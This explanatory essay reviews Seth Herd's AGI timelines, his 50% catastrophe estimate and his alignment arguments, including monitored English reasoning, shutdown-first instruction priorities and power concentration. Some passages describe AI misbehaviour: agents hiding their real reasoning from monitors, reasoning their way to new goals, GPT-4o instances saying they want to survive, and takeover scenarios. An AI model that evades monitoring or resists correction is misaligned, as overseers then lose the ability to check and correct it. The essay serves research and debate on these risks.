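*So where's this AI thing going* has the most recent dates in Herd's writing, but most of them aren't strictly his own estimates. He describes its statements about expert opinion as his guess at what experts collectively think, with more weight given to people who know more about a question and have spent longer on it. He adds that he is still biased toward his own views.

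According to the essay, AI might be able to do most desk jobs "in as little as a year or two", meaning late 2027 or 2028. Businesses would need more time to adopt it, and most physical jobs would take longer because robotics lags behind. Educated guesses range from two years to a few decades for AI that amounts to a new intelligent species, acting on its own and better than people at getting things done. Most specialists expect it within ten years, or by about 2036.

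The essay also reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI will probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, and that OpenAI aims to have AI that can replace its human researchers by March 2028. Both companies benefit from seeming close to this goal, but they also know more than outsiders about their unreleased models. Herd expects bottlenecks to keep AI from becoming vastly smarter than people that quickly, but thinks counting on unexpected delays would be wishful.

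These dates don't replace the 2024 estimate, because they are for different kinds of AI. But the order in which Herd expects things to happen has changed. In 2024 he expected a system that could learn anything to come first, and then to take years to become able to do most remote jobs. In the 2026 essay, AI starts to replace workers first, and the greater danger comes when it can improve itself. This fits his change of mind in February 2026, when he stopped being sure that human-level AI needs continual learning.

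### How the estimate compares with other evidence

The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

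If that pace continued, models would handle tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours) around September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) around October 2028. Those dates would make "most desk jobs" by 2028 look reasonable. But METR's tasks are largely software work, the newer ones have checkable answers, and the projection assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for most office jobs.

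The trend is also weak evidence about real AGI, because a model can finish a 27-hour task without learning anything it will remember the next day. In April 2025 Herd suspected that METR's tasks needed little memory, and thought that forgetting which subtasks were done might hold agents back on longer tasks. The horizon has kept growing since then, but METR's figures can't show whether agents have found good enough substitutes for memory or Herd was right that the tasks need little of it.

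In June 2026, Herd and six colleagues published a small survey of AI safety researchers on continual learning. The answers aren't Herd's own. Seven respondents estimated the chance that agents that keep learning during use would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. One respondent expected it to take 10 to 15 years.

Those three years end in June 2029, only about six months before Herd's five. Most of the seven therefore seem less optimistic about the technology than he was, but "widespread" is a stricter test than his, which requires only that one such system exist. One respondent who gave 40% would have given about 65% for working prototypes kept out of general use by cost, reliability or security. Four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would be a continual learner. The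 organizers called the survey low-effort, and answers to each forecasting question differed by as much as 70 percentage points.

Better-known forecasters disagree just as widely. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected that fixing agents' shortcomings, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. Two months later Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, thought continual learning would probably be solved in a satisfying way during 2026. As of December 2026, that hasn't clearly happened.

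The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his estimate the most. In June 2025, his median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person was 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The 2030 date is close to Herd's and is for a much more capable kind of AI, but a major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, not any solution to the memory problem.

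## How likely Herd thinks catastrophe is

On his LessWrong profile, Herd puts his p(doom), the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster, "in the 50% range, too complex to call". He describes the figure as an estimate "of our long-term survival as a species", which is the opposite of p(doom), but the two are equal at 50%.

Herd shows no calculation behind the figure and treats it mainly as a statement of how little anyone knows. He says he can't do better than 50%, despite having a good mix of relevant knowledge and having spent a lot of time working through scenarios. In an older version of the profile, he wrote that people with very high or very low estimates are overestimating their certainty.

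He repeated that criticism in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (September 2025), where he calls the gap between optimists and pessimists about alignment "a warning sign that perhaps no one understands this issue adequately". Some researchers find the behavior of current LLMs promising and others find it terrifying. Their answers to separate questions also correlate more strongly than he would expect if each person were weighing the evidence alone, so he suspects polarization. In the May 2026 essay on confirmation bias, Herd adds that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, and that it compounds because it acts at several stages of thinking.

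Herd says he shares intuitions with both optimists and pessimists. Someone who gave equal weight to an optimist's 10% and a pessimist's 90% would also arrive at 50%, and a few good experiments could change that person's estimate a lot. Herd thinks it fairly likely that alignment is possible but too hard for developers to get right on their own, so a little work by outsiders could decide the outcome.

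### Readable thoughts and obedient machines

Herd is hopeful in large part because LLM agents reason in English. If an agent planned to email a customer list to an outside address, the software could first give the plan and a set of written rules to a fresh copy of the LLM, which could block the email. The same check could apply whenever the agent tries to save a new belief about its goals. A supervising model could also periodically summarize the agent's thoughts and interrupt any that don't help with the task. Companies have ordinary reasons to pay for such checks, which prevent embarrassing mistakes and save computing power.

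Herd concluded in September 2025 that these measures might postpone dangerous reasoning but probably wouldn't prevent it forever. Developers could build them badly or cut corners to save money. A sufficiently intelligent agent would also realize that its reasoning was being monitored, and might learn to write harmless-looking justifications while doing the real thinking elsewhere. Herd says his hopes would "plummet" if written reasoning stopped being a fair guide to what the model was doing.

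That worry became more pressing a year later. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), a commentary on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the poor monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model alarming. Leaked architecture changes had briefly made the situation look even worse than it was, and Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings that might have started a race to the bottom.

Herd's other main hope is instruction-following, which means giving an AI the main goal of doing what its authorized users ask, as they meant it. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (May 2024), he argued that developers would probably give their AI this goal rather than human values in general, and that it would make any technical alignment method more likely to work. An AI with slightly wrong values might resist correction, but people could tell an obedient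 one to stop. They could also tell it to be honest about its intentions, to check before doing anything drastic, and to help align its successors. It would only need to be obedient enough, for long enough, to help people solve the harder problem of giving AI good values.

By May 2025, when he published *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd thought instruction-following would be harder than he had expected but even more likely to be tried. One difficulty is that current training rewards a model for carrying out the last instruction. An agent whose top priority is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off or given another job. Herd's fix is to make it care most about following the *next* instruction. But an agent that has been shut down can't follow the next instruction, so shutdown needs a still higher priority. His resulting priorities, in order,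 are to shut down if told to, stay open to new instructions, and do the current task. He admits this feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack".

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and these aims may conflict with obedience. Herd finds it hard to predict what will happen if an agent can remember its conclusions about how to settle such conflicts.

A commenter objected that instruction-following doesn't really avoid the problem of values, since an AI would have to understand everything a person cared about to understand perfectly what they meant. Herd agreed that the two goals lie on a continuum, but he still thought instruction-following would tolerate more mistakes, because the person can explain further and the AI can ask questions.

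Herd had also hoped for a slow takeoff, which would give people time to correct weaker systems and governments time to step in, but he has since become less confident that takeoff will be slow.

### Whether today's models are a guide

Another commenter on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* thought Herd was "massively overanchored on current AI technology". Herd had seen no real trend toward LLMs that resist jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and inferred that AGI built from them would probably be somewhat vulnerable too. The commenter replied that an AGI could do its own research, play against clever opponents, and find and fix its own biases, so the weaknesses of systems without those abilities are little evidence of what an AGI's would be.

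Herd accepted that jailbreaking might not be a problem for a more coherent and introspective AGI. But he said an advanced LLM would still be generating its thoughts, and asked what other form the commenter expected the first AI capable of takeover to have. The commenter did not dispute that it would be LLM-based, but objected to assuming that AGI will keep a property that current models have only because they lack certain abilities. People once similarly assumed that AI would be coldly logical and baffled by emotion because it would run on a computer.

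Herd answered that an assumption is worth making when it is probably right and allows more detailed work, which has to be judged case by case. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it doesn't justify the inference about jailbreaking. The objection also applies to his reasons for hope, because readable reasoning and a helpful manner are properties of today's models too. Four months later, Herd himself explained how the helpful manner might not last.

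### How an agent might come to new goals

In the September 2025 post, Herd imagines "SuperClaude", an improved version of Anthropic's Claude that works about as well as a smart, focused person and has a modest long-term memory. It is kind and honest, and has no hidden agenda. A user asks it to evaluate a product, so it sorts the reviews into real and fake. When it finishes, it asks itself why it was sorting reviews and remembers that it was evaluating the product. It then asks why it was doing that and remembers that the user wanted it to.

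Most of the time the agent would stop there and hand over the result. But its training taught it to look for the larger purpose behind a goal, since an agent that misunderstands the purpose may do useless work. Herd sees no clear boundary that would stop it from asking why it does what users want. Its deepest goals exist only as patterns in its weights, and neither the agent nor its developers know exactly what they are.

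An LLM agent might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions after all, that it can supply its own goals, or that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe. The risk grows if it reasons about how its values would apply if it ran the world, because nothing in its training resembled that situation. If it has even a little memory, one such conclusion could change its later behavior.

Herd doubts that ordinary training would prevent this. Training penalizes an agent only when it abandons its task, so the penalties become rare once the agent rarely strays. Training therefore stops strengthening the habit of staying on task at roughly the point where the habit is strong enough for the training tasks. A stronger temptation in the real world could overcome it. Developers could train specifically against examining top-level goals, but then they would be trying to build an agent that reasons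 brilliantly about everything except itself.

To judge whether misalignment is likely, Herd counts only the goals that could plausibly explain how current models behave, and asks whether the intended one is more likely than all the others together. He rejects the broader argument that misalignment is likely just because a huge number of goals are possible, since training does select particular ones. If the intended goal had a 40% chance and three others had 20% each, the intended goal would be the most likely, but the model would still probably have a different one. Herd gives no numbers of his own, but writes, "I don't like how my approximate count is coming up."

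Herd doesn't think we can expect a nice AI to choose nice goals just because kind ten-year-olds seldom grow into cruel adults. In his view, children have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working however much they reason. An LLM has only learned habits, so it can more easily reason its way to other goals.

There is little direct evidence about what happens when a model reasons at length about its goals, and Herd found no experiment that tested it. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues of whether GPT-4-era models would move sensibly from a subgoal back to the larger goal. There were also anecdotes, though Herd says plainly that they aren't data. Some versions of GPT-4o began telling users that they were conscious and wanted to survive, and in March 2025 a LessWrong moderator reported 10 to 20 submissions a day inspired by this or something similar.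 But a chatbot in a long conversation may be playing a part its user suggested, and these models weren't examining their goals while doing a job.

He also tried it once himself, questioning Claude Opus 4.1 about its goals. Claude could produce many of his arguments but needed a lot of prodding to go deep. It also suggested, more or less unprompted, that it might protect its values from reinterpretation by its future self. Herd had once hoped that an agent would do something like this by default, noticing that its goals could drift and locking in the ones people had given it. He now expects that the agent would first want to be sure which goals were really its own, and that this would start the dangerous line of thought. He credits the change largely to long conversations with Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization known for its pessimism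 about alignment.

### First attempts under pressure

Herd's simplest reason for fear is that people often get complex projects wrong the first time, and with AGI they "won't get many tries". He would stop AGI development if he could, but doesn't see how to get all of humanity to agree.

Competition makes careful work less likely. Training an agent thoroughly enough to keep it from rethinking its goals would bring little short-term benefit, and a company in a race has a strong incentive to believe its existing safeguards are good enough.

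On September 7, 2026, Herd posted about Pachocki's essay "An Alien Mind", describing it in the post's title as "newly cautious on alignment". Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki described growing dangers and hoped the industry would slow down. More caution at a leading company would remove some of the wishful thinking Herd worries about. But Pachocki's hope doesn't itself slow the industry, and he also expects AI to start improving itself within a few years.

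### Who gives the orders

Obedient AI also creates a danger, because someone has to give it instructions. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (August 2024), Herd asked what would happen if alignment worked and many people controlled superintelligent AI. Whoever first used it to invent weapons or build still better AI might be able to defeat everyone else, so each would have a reason to strike early. After the post was discussed, Herd thought humanity could survive if a few governments controlled a handful of such systems, but he doubted that this arrangement would be stable indefinitely.

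The risk of a takeover attempt depends heavily on the number of controllers. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of attempting a takeover, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be about 5% with five controllers and 63% with a hundred.

This reasoning led Herd to the unpopular conclusion that one person in control of AI would be less dangerous than many. He defended it in a debate with another LessWrong writer, cousin_it, which they revised privately for about a month and published in August 2026 as a joint post on the risks of AI that obeys only one person or a small group. Herd argued that past rulers behaved badly partly because they feared rivals, and that someone with completely secure power would be free to be generous and would probably become a better person over time. He put the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1% to 10% if one of the people most likely to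 gain control did so. In the longer companion post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he calls himself "guardedly optimistic".

cousin_it answered with history. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly at the same time, and the difference was how much power he had over each. cousin_it also expected defenses to improve along with weapons, so that one person's AI could cure the virus another person's AI had designed. Herd thinks this would have to hold for every kind of weapon, since a single exception could be fatal.

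Neither Herd nor cousin_it can point to a ruler who had no rivals and needed nothing from the population, so the evidence on both sides is indirect. Herd answers the worry about a cruel ruler better than the worry about an indifferent one. He says a ruler only has to care about people's well-being slightly more than they want people to suffer. But cousin_it notes that a ruler with unlimited resources might, without any sadism, create new favorites and discard the rest of humanity.

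Both would prefer either not to build such AI or to build AI with good values of its own. Herd's preference for fewer controllers also depends on his fear of misalignment, because each extra group racing to build superintelligence adds another chance of misaligned AI. He says he would be undecided without that fear.

### Why the figure has not moved

Herd's profile has become more pessimistic. In a copy from December 2025, Herd thinks people can probably align LLM agents "even when they're more autonomous and competent than humans", and could probably keep them aligned as they became much smarter. In the September 2026 version, he expects this to work up to about human level, after which "it gets really dicey", and he calls it "a definite maybe" whether alignment would last beyond that point. The older text may have been written well before December 2025, since it doesn't mention the September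 2025 post that Herd describes in the newer version as his latest thinking.

Herd was even more hopeful in a comment saved with the older profile. Replying to someone worried about models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, he wrote that the approach could probably be made safe without a major change in policy or research direction, but added that he just didn't know. By September 2025, his work on how agents might rethink their goals had left him "even more pessimistic".

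Both versions of the profile give the same 50%. Herd may not have revisited the number, or he may still find the question too complex to predict, in which case new arguments can change his mood without changing his estimate. But the figure is now harder to reconcile with his other writing. If survival requires both that alignment works and that the people in control don't cause a disaster, and the second has an 80% chance once the first is met, then a 50% chance of survival requires about a 63% chance that alignment works. Herd now thinks misalignment is likely *by default*, so to stay at 50% he has to expect that someone will probably change the default, or that people will stop building AGI before it matters.
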